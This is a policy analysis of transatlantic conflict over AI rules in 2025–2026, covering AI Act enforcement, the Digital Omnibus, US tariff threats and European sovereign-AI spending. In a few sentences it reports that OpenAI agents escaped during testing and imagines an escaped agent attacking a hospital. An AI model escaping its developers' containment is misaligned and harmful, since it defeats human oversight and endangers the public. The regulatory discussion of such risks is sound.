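According to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026), Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was still assessing the replies.

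The Commission has started cautiously, asking questions for four months without imposing a penalty. The small staff, the novelty of the law or fear of American retaliation could explain this, and the Commission's actions so far are consistent with each explanation.

### Do the rules target American companies?

American officials object that the EU is regulating an industry it doesn't have. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill AI just as it was taking off. Two months later, the American mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft Code of Practice. In September 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, launched the Carolina Principles, which urge G20 governments not to create new AI rules or regulators. He argued that a new technology does not always require a new policy, according to Stan.

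The first part of the objection is that the costs fall mainly on American companies, which build most of the models above the threshold. The second is that these companies are in a race with China, so the time their engineers spend answering questions from EU regulators could weaken the American lead. The US government also has little influence over the rules, because it has no vote in the EU.

The Commission replies that the Act applies to any developer that puts a model on the European market, wherever its headquarters are. The threshold also covers models trained with less computation than the leading American ones. Epoch AI estimates that training Mistral's Large 2, from 2024, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, twice the threshold. Chinese developers have the same duties, although a company that publishes its weights for free and has no European office or revenue is hard to fine.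 American companies are the easiest large targets for enforcement, although the law does not single them out.

The claim that the Act slows AI down is weaker. Developers do not need the Commission's approval before they release a model. The US government, by contrast, delayed the general release of GPT-5.6 for 12 days in 2026 and forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. The EU has not publicly done anything comparable to a frontier model under the Act. The Act's rules still add paperwork and legal risk, which could cause delays that never become public.

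The best European argument is that Europeans bear risks from American AI without any control over its development. An agent that escapes from a laboratory in San Francisco can attack a hospital in Lyon, but Europeans cannot vote for the American officials who oversee OpenAI and have no say in how it tests its models. EU rules give them some influence over that risk by setting conditions for selling AI in the EU. This argument is strongest for rules on security, testing and incident reporting. It is weaker for rules on copyright, which mainly affect who gets paid for training data.

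Virkkunen also argues that the two systems are closer than they look. According to Stan, she told Axios that Europe regulates in advance while the United States often relies on court cases, and that American states already have hundreds of AI rules. Meta's settlement with 51 attorneys general in August 2026, in which it agreed to limit teenagers' use of Instagram and Facebook, partly supports her argument. But courts usually act after someone has been harmed, which may be too late for the risks that the AI Act calls systemic.

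### Worldwide compliance or European exclusion

Companies often follow EU rules worldwide because making separate versions of a product costs more than making one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this tendency the Brussels Effect. It depends on the size of the European market and on how easily a company can separate its European business from the rest.

The Brussels Effect should be stronger for rules about how companies develop a model than for rules about what they may offer to users. Training a frontier model is so expensive that few developers would build a second version for Europe, so if the Code leads a company to protect its weights better or test for biological risks, customers everywhere benefit. But a developer can easily block a finished model or feature in Europe while offering it elsewhere.

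OpenAI provides an early example of worldwide compliance. In March 2023 the Italian data-protection authority ordered it to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy. The authority's demands included a way for people to object to the use of their data for training. In late April OpenAI let users everywhere turn off their chat history, which kept those conversations out of training, and three days later it restored the service in Italy. OpenAI may have planned the feature anyway, but the timing suggests that Italian pressure at least hastened it.

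European rules can also spread through other countries' laws. South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, combines duties for "high-impact" uses of AI with safety duties for models above a compute threshold. California passed a law in 2025 that requires frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Both laws resemble the European approach, but several American developers had safety frameworks before the EU's Code existed, so the resemblance is not entirely due to the EU.

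There are equally clear cases of companies keeping products out of Europe:

| Company | What it did | Rules involved |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Launched its chatbot Bard in the EU in July 2023, two months after opening it to 180 countries and territories | Data protection |
| Apple | Released its AI features for iPhones in the EU in April 2025, about six months after the United States | Competition rules for large digital platforms |
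| Meta | Excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for Llama models that handle images, from 2024 | Mainly uncertainty about data protection |

None of these companies mainly blamed the AI Act. But the Act adds to existing rules, and the combined burden matters more than any single law to a business deciding whether to launch in Europe. Google and Apple eventually launched their products, which suggests the European market was too valuable to give up. Meta was giving its models away, so it had less revenue to lose by excluding Europeans.

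AGI could make American developers more or less willing to comply with European rules. A larger European market for AI services would give them more reason to comply. But if computing power remains scarce and customers elsewhere will buy everything a developer can supply, it can serve Europe last and lose little revenue. American companies would then have more bargaining power over the rules.

### Why the EU postponed parts of the Act

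The EU began to retreat from some of its AI plans in 2025. In February the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed AI liability directive, which would have made it easier for people to sue over harm from AI. In November it proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. The final version, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the rules it postponed were due to apply.

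The main change concerns "high-risk" systems, which are AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as choosing job applicants or controlling the safety of a product. They are a different category from models with systemic risk. The EU delayed the rules for sensitive uses by 16 months, to December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products by 12 months, to August 2028. It also softened the duty to train staff in AI and gave medium-sized companies some of the concessions that small ones already had. Providers of existing AI systems got four more months to start marking AI-generated content.

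The amendments made other parts of the Act stricter. They banned AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, and they gave the AI Office sole responsibility for supervising most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The duties for frontier models stayed in place, and enforcement began on schedule.

The Commission's official explanation for postponing companies' duties is that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the necessary authorities. Companies would have had to comply with rules before anyone could tell them exactly how. This was a real problem, but it doesn't fully explain why the Commission also relaxed the duties.

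European companies had asked for more than they got. In July 2025, the heads of more than 40 of them, including Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Mistral, called for a two-year pause that would also have covered general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) justified the proposal with the same arguments these companies had made, about competitiveness and lighter burdens.

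American pressure in the same period included Vance's speech, the letter about the Code, Trump's threats of tariffs over European digital rules, and lobbying by American technology companies for a delay. In February 2025, Virkkunen denied that the Commission was cutting back its rules because of the United States.

The details suggest that European demands mattered more. The machinery industry, which is strong in Germany and Italy, is one of the clearest winners, because the EU moved AI in machinery out of most of the Act and into separate machinery rules. Disagreement over how to treat such regulated products delayed the final deal, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*. If the Commission had mainly wanted to please the White House, it would have had more reason to postpone its powers over frontier developers, which had not yet taken effect.

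American pressure probably still helped. It made keeping the original timetable look riskier and gave European companies a powerful ally. It may also affect enforcement, where the Commission can show restraint without changing any law. The Commission's decision on whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic will be better evidence of its independence than the Omnibus.

### Models that companies use only internally

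The AI Act mostly regulates products. Its duties depend on a company putting a model on the European market, and it exempts earlier research, testing and development. This works well for models that become dangerous only when customers use them. But the incidents the Commission is investigating happened during testing, and American developers already have internal models far more capable than their public ones.

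Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers such cases. The main argument that it does not is the exemption for research. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* points out that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that companies use only for research, development or prototyping before release. On this reading, the AI Office could not act on OpenAI's escaped agents unless the law covered them for some other reason.

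The Commission, for its part, can point to Article 55, which requires developers to assess risks that may come from the "development" of a systemic-risk model, as well as from its sale or use. The Act's preamble has an exception for models that a company uses purely internally, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the exception does not cover models with systemic risk. Sources told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

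The Commission's guidelines also treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. This strengthens the Commission's case when a developer later sells the model in Europe, because the duty to manage risks would then cover the period before release. It helps much less with a model that never goes on sale. The Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

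Even if the Commission won in court, it would struggle to enforce the rules because it relies on developers for information about their models. In an open letter described by Uuk, campaigners and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, urge the EU to build the capacity to check developers' claims about compute and test results. But most of the data centres and staff would be in the United States, so European inspectors would need American cooperation.

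The sanctions would also be weaker. The Commission cannot withdraw a model from the market if nobody in Europe can buy it, so it could only impose fines. A company that expects an internal model to speed up its research by a year might consider a fine of 3 per cent of turnover worth paying.

The US government could also forbid American developers from cooperating with the AI Office. The AI Office would need access to an unreleased model to evaluate it, and American officials might treat that access as an export. If they issued an order like the one in June 2026, the developer would have to choose between a European fine and American criminal penalties. It would almost certainly obey Washington. The Commission could then either fine the company for obeying American law or accept that it cannot enforce its rules on the most capable models.

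As AI approaches AGI, both governments would have more at stake in this choice. A company could use an internal model to design its successor, so the most dangerous period might come before any product reaches customers. Europeans would have good reason to want information then, since an escaped or stolen model could harm them wherever it was built. American officials would have equally strong reasons to keep foreigners away from what they might regard as the country's most valuable military secret. As a compromise, American evaluators might test the model and share their conclusions with the AI Office, but the EU would then have to trust a government that wants its own companies to win.

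## Tariff threats and retaliation

If the Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act, the United States may respond with tariffs on European goods. Trump has already threatened tariffs over fines on Google, and his administration has linked European digital rules to its tariffs on steel. The EU has a law for resisting this kind of pressure, the Anti-Coercion Instrument, but has been reluctant to use it.

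### From digital rules to cars and steel

In 2024 the EU had a goods surplus of about €200 billion with the United States and a services deficit of about €150 billion. Disputes over digital rules begin with American services, but Washington has few large European technology companies to punish in return, so it can do more damage by taxing German cars or French wine. American digital services are a bigger target for the EU than American goods.

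Under Section 301, the United States can put duties on any goods from a country it is investigating, even if their makers have nothing to do with the disputed policy. The Office of the US Trade Representative cited this power in a notice about digital taxes (USTR, 2021). A trade specialist quoted by 冯 (2026), in *特朗普威胁对欧盟加征巨额报复性关税，为何又是“301调查”？*, described putting duties on unrelated goods as opening a new battlefield. Carmakers may then lobby their governments to soften a digital rule that doesn't apply to them.

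Tariffs can also be far larger than the fines that provoke them. The EU exported about €530 billion of goods to the United States in 2024, so raising tariffs on all of them by one percentage point would bring in about €5.3 billion a year if trade stayed the same. That is about six times the €890 million the Commission fined Google in July 2026. American importers would pay the tariff first, but European exporters would lose sales or have to cut prices.

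American officials have explicitly linked tariffs to Europe's digital rules. In November 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told European ministers that the United States would discuss its 50 per cent tariffs on steel and aluminium if the EU took a more balanced approach to those rules. Teresa Ribera, the EU's competition commissioner, called this blackmail. In 2024, before he became vice president, JD Vance went further and suggested that American support for NATO should depend on Europe respecting free speech. He was discussing European pressure on Elon Musk's platform X.

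### How the two procedures work

A company can petition for a Section 301 investigation, or the US Trade Representative (USTR) can open one itself. USTR must request consultations with the foreign government, and it collects written comments and holds a hearing. In most cases it has up to 12 months to decide whether a policy is unreasonable or discriminatory and burdens American commerce. It then normally has 30 days to act, but can delay for up to 180 more. It can impose tariffs on goods, or fees and restrictions on services, without a vote in Congress.

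US tariff investigations can move much faster than their deadlines suggest. On 12 March 2026, USTR opened investigations into whether dozens of economies, including the EU, had failed to ban goods made with forced labour (USTR, 2026). The resulting tariffs took effect 134 days later, on 24 July. A parallel case on excess manufacturing capacity had a hearing in May (USTR, 2026) but did not lead to proposed tariffs until November.

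The Anti-Coercion Instrument, in force since December 2023, covers a foreign government's threats as well as measures it has already taken. The Commission normally has four months to examine whether that government is using trade or investment to force a policy change. The Council then has 8 to 10 weeks to decide by qualified majority whether this is coercion. If it is, the Commission must first try to negotiate. If the talks fail, it can propose countermeasures, and representatives of the member states vote on them. Countermeasures can include tariffs, limits on services and investment, exclusion from public contracts and weaker protection for intellectual property.

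If the Commission had opened a case on 24 July 2026, when Trump threatened tariffs over the latest Google fine, the first two stages could have lasted until early February 2027. That is not much slower than a typical Section 301 case. The larger difference is that USTR answers to one president, while the Commission needs the support of most EU governments.

The Commission also has to show what the pressure is meant to achieve. This would be fairly easy for tariffs imposed over the Google fine, since Trump said openly that he wanted the EU's penalties reversed. It would be harder for tariffs imposed over excess capacity, even if American negotiators privately offered to lower them in return for weaker digital rules.

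### The August 2025 deal

In July 2025 Trump threatened a 30 per cent tariff on most European goods. Later that month he and Ursula von der Leyen agreed on a lower rate at his golf course in Turnberry, Scotland. The details are in a joint statement, which the European Commission published as *Joint Statement on a United States-European Union framework on an agreement* (2025) and the White House published as *Joint Statement Between the United States and the European Union* (2025).

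The 15 per cent rate includes the ordinary tariff. The total tariff on a machine ordinarily taxed at 2 per cent would therefore be 15 per cent, not 17, while the tariff on a product ordinarily taxed at 20 per cent would stay at 20. The statement also limits tariffs on European cars to 15 per cent in most cases, but for steel and aluminium it contains only a promise to consider a solution.

| Subject | Promise in the official text | Position in early December 2026 |
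|---|---|---|
| Most European goods | The United States "commits" to the 15% rate | The tariffs' original legal basis is gone, but the Commission wants the ceiling kept |
| American industrial goods | The EU "intends to eliminate" its tariffs | The European Parliament voted on the cuts in June 2026 |
| AI chips | The EU "intends to purchase" at least $40 billion worth | The text sets no deadline or penalty |
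| Technology security | The EU "plans to work" with the United States on matching requirements | The text sets no deadline |
| Digital trade | Both "commit to address" unjustified barriers | They disagree about which barriers are unjustified |
| Defence equipment | The EU "plans to substantially increase" purchases from the United States | The text gives no amount or date |

The statement is not legally binding, as the German Marshall Fund (2025) pointed out. The Commission also could not deliver all of it, because private companies and national governments buy most of Europe's AI chips, and national governments buy most of its weapons.

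The EU promised to adopt security requirements in line with American ones so that chips do not leak to hostile countries, and the United States promised to try to help chip exports "once such requirements are in place". The EU therefore said it would buy the chips before it had any firm promise that the United States would supply them. If American officials later found European security inadequate, they could cite that condition to justify delaying exports.

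On digital trade, the EU promised not to introduce network usage fees, which would make large websites pay telecoms companies for carrying their traffic. Both sides also ruled out customs duties on electronic transmissions, which arguably include answers from an AI model in another country. The text does not mention the AI Act or the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. The Commission can say that it never agreed to change these laws, while American officials can still call them unjustified barriers.

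### Fines, visa bans and Greenland

Two weeks after the joint statement, the Commission fined Google about $3.5 billion for favouring its own advertising technology. Trump threatened a Section 301 investigation the same day, according to The Washington Times (2025). In early December the Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms. It objected to X's misleading blue check marks, its poor advertising records and its refusal to give researchers data. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the fine an attack on the American people.

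The administration then threatened European service companies directly. On 16 December, USTR named Siemens and Spotify among its possible targets, Transport Topics reported. The list in Accounting Today's *US threatens to retaliate against EU firms over digital tax* also includes DHL, SAP and Mistral. USTR said American law permitted "fees or restrictions on foreign services". Mistral could lose American customers as a result, although it did not write the disputed rules.

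A week later the State Department barred five Europeans from the United States. They were Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who helped write the Digital Services Act, and four people who run groups campaigning against online hate and disinformation. A visa ban needs no trade investigation, and it gives officials who enforce digital rules a personal reason to be cautious.

The most serious threat was over Greenland, a self-governing part of Denmark, rather than technology. On 17 January 2026 Trump said he would impose a 10 per cent tariff on eight European countries, including Denmark, France and Germany, from 1 February. The tariff would rise to 25 per cent in June and stay until the United States had a deal to buy Greenland. All eight are NATO members and had recently sent small numbers of soldiers to the island.

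The European Parliament stopped work on the tariff cuts the EU had promised. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, called for the EU to use the Anti-Coercion Instrument, and the Commission could have let its suspended tariffs on €93 billion of American goods take effect. Trump withdrew the threat on 21 January after meeting NATO's secretary general, and the EU kept its own tariffs suspended. American share prices had fallen sharply the day before, so European pressure may not have been the main reason for Trump's withdrawal of the threat.

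### Tariffs after the Supreme Court ruling

In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a law on emergency economic powers did not let the president impose tariffs. Trump had used that law to set country-by-country tariffs, including the EU's 15 per cent rate. On 24 February he replaced them with a 10 per cent surcharge on nearly all imports, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2026). Section 122 of a different law allowed this for only 150 days. The surcharge was added to ordinary tariffs, so a European cheese with an ordinary tariff of 10 per cent would have been taxed at 20 per cent, more than the deal allowed.

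According to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026), USTR said it would use Section 301 to address many of the same issues as the tariffs that were struck down. The ruling therefore mostly made it slower to impose tariffs. Trump could no longer use emergency powers to impose a tariff on Denmark within two weeks, but he could still order an investigation and impose one months later.

In June Trump threatened a 100 per cent tariff on French wine unless France dropped its digital services tax. According to Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs*, he then threatened the same tariff on imports from EU countries planning new taxes of this kind. He also promised "much higher" tariffs if the EU did not remove its duties on American industrial goods by 4 July. Reuters' *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos* (2026) described the EU as giving in on 16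 June, although the European Parliament had secured safeguard clauses in case the United States broke its side of the deal.

In April, the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, said his government was discussing the Digital Markets Act with the Commission for the first time. In *The Case for Using Section 301 to Retaliate Against Discriminatory EU Policies* (2026), the think tank ITIF was already planning for those talks to fail. The talks came under severe strain in July. Twenty-five American lawmakers urged Trump to open trade investigations into European technology rules (Foo 2026: *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*).

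On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million for favouring its own services in search results and restricting how app developers could direct customers to cheaper offers. Greer replied that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire" (USTR, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty*, 2026). The next day, Trump announced a Section 301 investigation and predicted a "substantial" tariff (Superville and Binkley, *Trump says the US will investigate EU trade practices*, 2026). USTR does not appear to have published a formal notice opening that investigation by early December.

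The new forced-labour tariffs of 10 to 12.5 per cent took effect on the day of Trump's announcement. Euronews' *EU set to bow to fresh US tariffs after current regime lapses* (2026) had reported that the EU was ready to accept replacement tariffs. USTR has also opened a Section 301 case against a single member state, Germany, over what it pays for innovative medicines, with a hearing in September (USTR, 2026). The case could divide the EU, because any penalty might fall only on German exporters.

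On 25 November the administration proposed tariffs on 14 economies it accused of overproduction. NewsIreland.EU's *US threatens EU with new tariffs* (2026) puts the rate for the EU at 15 per cent. That matches the rate in the 2025 deal, so the administration may be restoring the old tariff on a firmer legal basis. An official quoted in Jones's *US proposes Section 301 tariffs on China, EU and dozens of countries* (2026) said the duties would cover only a fraction of each country's goods and often would not be added to existing duties. Where they were added, a product already subject to a 10 per cent forced-labour tariff would face a combined rate of at least 25 per cent.

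The Commission told Washington to respect the 15 per cent tariff ceiling (Gaveas, 2026, *Κομισιόν προς ΗΠΑ*). The US administration hopes to finish the remaining steps by January. At about the same time, the Commission may decide whether to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, so it would have to consider whether doing so could lead to higher tariffs. A court may weaken the American position, because judges recently seemed ready to rule against the forced-labour tariffs.

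### Do allies concede more?

The political scientist Daniel Drezner argued in *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999) that states threaten allies less often than rivals but win larger concessions from them when they do. He attributed this to both sides' expectations of future disputes. A rival prefers to resist because it fears that anything it gives up now will weaken it next time, while an ally worries less about this because it expects fewer disputes.

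Suppose, with invented numbers, that a target country would lose 60 if a threatened sanction went ahead. An ally that considers only this immediate loss would concede anything worth less than 60 to avoid it. A rival would concede less than 20 if it counts each unit conceded as a loss of three because of the effect on later disputes. The threatening state might also lose 30 by carrying out the threat. It may accept that loss to weaken a rival, but it gains nothing from weakening an ally, so it threatens an ally only when it expects a large concession.

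| Date | What Trump or his officials wanted | Threat | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Better trade terms | 30% tariff | The EU accepted 15% and promised to cut its own tariffs |
| September 2025 | No more fines on American technology companies | Section 301 investigation | The Commission later fined X and Google |
| December 2025 | Weaker digital rules | Fees or restrictions on European service companies | The Digital Markets Act stayed in force |
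| January 2026 | Greenland | Tariffs on eight countries | Trump withdrew the threat |
| June 2026 | The promised EU tariff cuts by 4 July | "Much higher" tariffs | The EU gave way |
| July 2026 | Reversal of European fines | "Substantial" tariff | No public reversal of the Google fine by early December |

Six threats in about a year seem inconsistent with restraint towards allies. Drezner's theory can partly explain them, because it focuses on how much conflict governments expect, regardless of the treaties they have signed. The Trump administration sees the EU as an economic competitor, so it may treat the EU more like a rival.

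The evidence on concessions is mixed. In 2025 the EU accepted higher US tariffs without retaliating, while China retaliated with tariffs and limits on rare earth exports until it and the United States agreed a truce. That fits Drezner's argument. But the EU's two clear concessions were about tariffs. It did not give up Greenland or repeal a digital law, perhaps because changing one law under threat would invite threats against others.

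Quiet concessions are harder to count than public ones. In early September 2025 the Commission delayed the Google advertising fine for several days after its trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, raised concerns. It could similarly slow an AI investigation or reduce a fine without saying why. Drezner noted in later work that threats often succeed before anyone imposes sanctions, so a record of public disputes probably understates how well threats work.

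If Drezner is right, repeated threats should also become less effective, because the target comes to expect more of them. Parliament's safeguard clauses are a small sign of this. When the November tariffs were about to appear, Bernd Lange, who chairs its trade committee, warned in *Neue US-Zölle* that European concessions were not a blank cheque. But the record is too short to show a trend, and European dependence on American protection could explain the concessions just as well as Drezner's theory.

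### Why the EU has held back

Negele and colleagues point to Europe's dependence on the United States for security guarantees, energy supplies and digital infrastructure. In March 2025 the Trump administration suspended military aid and intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week, which showed how quickly American support could stop. When the EU accepted the Turnberry terms that July, Šefčovič said the deal was also about security and Ukraine. A government that needs American air defences for Ukraine may accept a bad tariff rate to keep receiving them.

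Europe also depends on the United States for energy. After cutting its imports of Russian gas, the EU began buying more than half of its liquefied natural gas from the United States. In the joint statement, it said it intended to buy $750 billion of American energy by 2028. These purchases would help Europe replace Russian energy but make it more vulnerable to American pressure.

Member states also want to protect different industries. German carmakers sell many cars in the United States, Ireland exports medicines there, and France and Italy export wine. In March 2025 the EU planned a tariff on American whiskey, and Trump threatened a tariff of 200 per cent on European wine and spirits. The Commission left bourbon off its tariff list in April after France, Italy and Ireland objected.

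Despite these divisions, the EU approved lists of retaliatory tariffs on American goods in April and July 2025, with only Hungary voting against them. Most governments were willing to prepare retaliation but did not want to be responsible for the consequences. They also knew that the tariffs would raise prices for European buyers.

Supporters of a firmer response argue that restraint encourages further demands. Trump dropped his Greenland threat after European leaders discussed retaliation, although opposition within his own party may also have influenced him. The best argument for caution is that the United States could respond by reducing military support, which European countries cannot quickly replace. Even a trade war that Europe could win economically might be too dangerous while Russia is fighting in Ukraine.

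### What retaliation against American AI would cost

The Anti-Coercion Instrument would let the EU tax or restrict American AI services. Suppose, with invented numbers, that European customers pay €10 billion a year for services worth €30 billion to them. If the EU banned those services, its economy would lose the €20 billion difference. American developers would lose €10 billion in revenue but save the cost of serving Europe. While computing power is scarce, they could sell much of the computing capacity this frees to customers elsewhere.

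A tax would do less damage but might not create much pressure. If customers kept buying at a 20 per cent higher price, they would pay €2 billion more, and the money would go to European governments. The developers would lose money only if they had to cut their prices or if customers left, and customers who left would mostly have to use weaker models. A tax might also break the promise on electronic transmissions in the joint statement.

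To limit the harm to itself, the EU could retaliate by excluding American companies from selected public contracts or restricting their advertising business, while exempting hospitals and cyber defenders from any limits on AI. But the Trump administration could respond by restricting access to frontier models or delaying chip exports. Europe would then lose some of the AI services the exemptions were meant to protect.

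The balance would get worse for Europe as AI improved. If European customers paid €20 billion a year for services worth €200 billion to them, a ban would cost Europe €180 billion a year and American companies €20 billion in revenue. Europe would then lose €9 for every €1 of lost American revenue, up from €2. Washington would have little reason to believe a threat to ban these services unless European customers had a good alternative.

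## Europe's efforts to depend less on American AI

A European threat to tax or ban American AI would be more credible if customers could switch to other suppliers. Since 2025 the EU has announced money for data centres, proposed a law that favours European cloud companies for sensitive public work, and concluded that it needs frontier models of its own. Most of this is still a target or a proposal. American officials and companies are already objecting, which gives Europeans another reason to look for alternatives.

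### A feedback loop

A European government's fear of losing access to American services can reinforce itself. The government starts to favour European suppliers, and American companies that lose contracts complain to the US government, which threatens tariffs or restrictions on European companies. These threats make a cut-off look more likely, so the European government moves more of its business away from American companies.

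The fear has several sources. In February 2025 the United States imposed sanctions on officials of the International Criminal Court in The Hague, who then lost access to Visa, Mastercard and Amazon. Propp (2026) argues in *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* that this helped convince Europe it could no longer rely on American cloud companies. Scott (2026), in *The EU and US Can’t Agree on Tech — or Trust*, identifies Trump's attempt to acquire Greenland as the turning point for European officials. The June 2026 cut-off then led to what Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described as a worldwide rush for sovereign AI.

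The United States can begin to respond before Europe has acted. In April 2026, two months before the Commission published its cloud proposal, Congressman Ben Cline cited it at a hearing as one of several measures targeting American companies. According to the IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026), Greer replied that his office was making an inventory of such laws.

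How far the loop goes depends on how strongly each side reacts. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Europe moves €1 billion of purchases to its own suppliers, and the American response frightens it into moving another €0.5 billion. If each later round is also half as large as the one before, the total approaches €2 billion. If each round is instead nine tenths as large as the one before, the total approaches €10 billion. If the rounds don't shrink, Europe keeps moving purchases until it has none left to move.

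So far the reactions seem to be shrinking, partly because Europe has few other suppliers to move to. American companies have also adapted. Amazon opened a separate European Sovereign Cloud in January 2026, and Microsoft sells software that governments can run without an outside connection. In *$100B sovereign AI boom*, the investment research firm Sacra counts the large American cloud companies among the biggest beneficiaries of the demand for sovereignty. If European buyers accept these products, American companies lose few sales and have less to complain about, but Europe remains almost as exposed to orders from Washington as before.

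### Targets, proposals and money

The largest sum the EU has announced for AI is the €200 billion InvestAI plan, which von der Leyen presented in February 2025. Companies and investors had pledged €150 billion of it, and only about €7 billion is new public money. The plan includes €20 billion for up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each.

| Measure | Date | Money | Status in early December 2026 |
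|---|---|---|---|
| InvestAI | February 2025 | €200 billion target, about €7 billion of it new public money | An investment target, not a law |
| AI gigafactories | February 2025 | €20 billion, within InvestAI | The Council adopted enabling rules in January 2026, but the EU has since scaled down its plans |
| Apply AI strategy, including a frontier AI initiative | October 2025 | About €1 billion, from existing programmes | A Commission strategy |
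| Cloud and AI Development Act | June 2026 | Mostly rules for public buyers and data centres | A proposal |
| Action Plan on Cybersecurity and AI | July 2026 | Estimates a need for hundreds of billions of euros | A Commission plan |
| Sovereign Tech Equity Fund | November 2026 | Would invest in technology companies | A proposal, within the Quantum Act |
| Industrial AI blueprint | November 2026 | No budget of its own | Recommendations, which the Commission is reviewing |

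Most of the money actually spent has gone to public supercomputers and the smaller "AI factories" attached to them. The EU and its members have set aside about €10 billion for these between 2021 and 2027.

Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* puts the capital spending of five American companies above $700 billion in 2026, or nearly $2 billion a day. At that rate, they spend as much as InvestAI's new public money about every four days. Even the full €200 billion, which Europe would spend over several years, is only about a third of what those companies spend in 2026.

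The Commission now accepts that its earlier plans were too small. In its July action plan, it calls for sovereign frontier AI, says that public finances can cover only part of the cost, and warns that "the cost of not building it may be even larger". Sevenard and Cook (2026), who quote this warning in *Mythos and the Coming End of European Digital Sovereignty*, doubt that a politically divided EU can act on it. None of the measures since July provides money on the scale needed, which gives their doubt some support.

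The industrial blueprint comes from Jim Hagemann Snabe, the EU's special envoy for industrial AI. He had planned to report in March 2027 but published early because AI was advancing quickly. According to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth* (2026), he proposes ten initiatives, with goals for 2030 and first steps within 12 months. One goal is to raise Europe's share of the world's compute to 15 per cent. In the Europe 2031 forecast, 21 gigawatts would give Europe only about 5 per cent in 2031, so a 15 per cent share would require roughly 60 gigawatts.

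Snabe gives Europe 12 to 18 months to catch up (Euronews, *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China*, 2026). Earlier in November, a group including the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the economist Philippe Aghion asked for a dedicated AI allocation in the EU's next long-term budget (Euronews, *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'*, 2026). That budget starts in 2028, so if Snabe is right, much of the money would arrive just as Europe's chance to catch up was ending.

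### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, or CADA, is meant to create a market for European suppliers. Their share of the European cloud market fell from about 29 per cent in 2017 to around 15 per cent in 2022, while Amazon, Microsoft and Google now hold more than 70 per cent. CADA would set four levels of protection from foreign control, and public authorities would choose a level according to the risk. An AI model that a ministry uses over the internet would probably count as a cloud service, so the levels could affect American AI developers too.

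| Level | Main requirement | Share of public contracts (Commission estimate) | Could an American company qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Data and servers in the EU, and no duty to report software flaws to a foreign government before anyone has exploited them | About 70% | Probably, although some US reporting laws may conflict |
| 2 | Protection against foreign access to data and foreign shutdowns | About 20% | With difficulty, because US law can require both |
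| 3 | No foreign control of the provider | Less than 10% | Only if the Commission exempts the United States |
| 4 | No foreign control of the provider or its software | About 1% | No |

American law makes level 2 difficult because it applies to American companies wherever they operate. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from an American provider even if the data is in Germany. The Dutch government recently cited this law when it stopped an American company from buying the operator of the Dutch national ID system. An exemption from level 3 would require, among other things, that a country cannot force its providers to disrupt their services. After the June order, the United States would struggle to meet that condition.

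The restrictions are narrower than American critics imply. Propp points out that authorities could ignore the required level if no adequate alternative existed. French regulators and courts decided in 2023 that only Microsoft could run the country's health data platform, although France has since chosen to move it to a French provider.

Public buyers of cloud and AI services would also have to give credit for technology developed in Europe. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) puts the suggested maximum at 15 points out of 120. An American bidder that earned 100 of the other 105 points would still beat a European bidder that earned 84 of them plus all 15 for European technology.

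CADA may be too weak to create large European competitors. The French cloud company OVHcloud estimates it needs 15 per cent of public procurement closed to foreign competition. On the Commission's figures, levels 3 and 4 together cover less than 11 per cent, which several European companies would have to share. The stricter levels also apply only to services that help preserve public order. Open Future's *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a critical study by supporters of open European technology, concludes that the law is more likely to preserve than change the status quo.

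The law would also make data centres easier to build. The Commission wants to triple the EU's capacity in five to seven years, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). Every member state would have to designate at least one zone where approval takes no more than 12 months, a quarter of the current average. These measures may matter more for AGI than CADA's procurement rules, but meeting the target would mean capacity grows by only 17 to 25 per cent a year.

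None of this is law yet. The Parliament and the Council were still considering the proposal in mid-November, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026).

### The American response

In April Greer said that if American companies could not operate freely in Europe, "we will control European service providers in the United States". He was mainly discussing the Digital Markets Act, but the threat could apply equally to CADA. The administration also objects to European preferences in other technologies. In October the Lithuanian news site 15min relayed a Financial Times report that Andrew Puzder, the American ambassador to the EU, had warned of consequences if Europe limited SpaceX's access to satellite radio frequencies.

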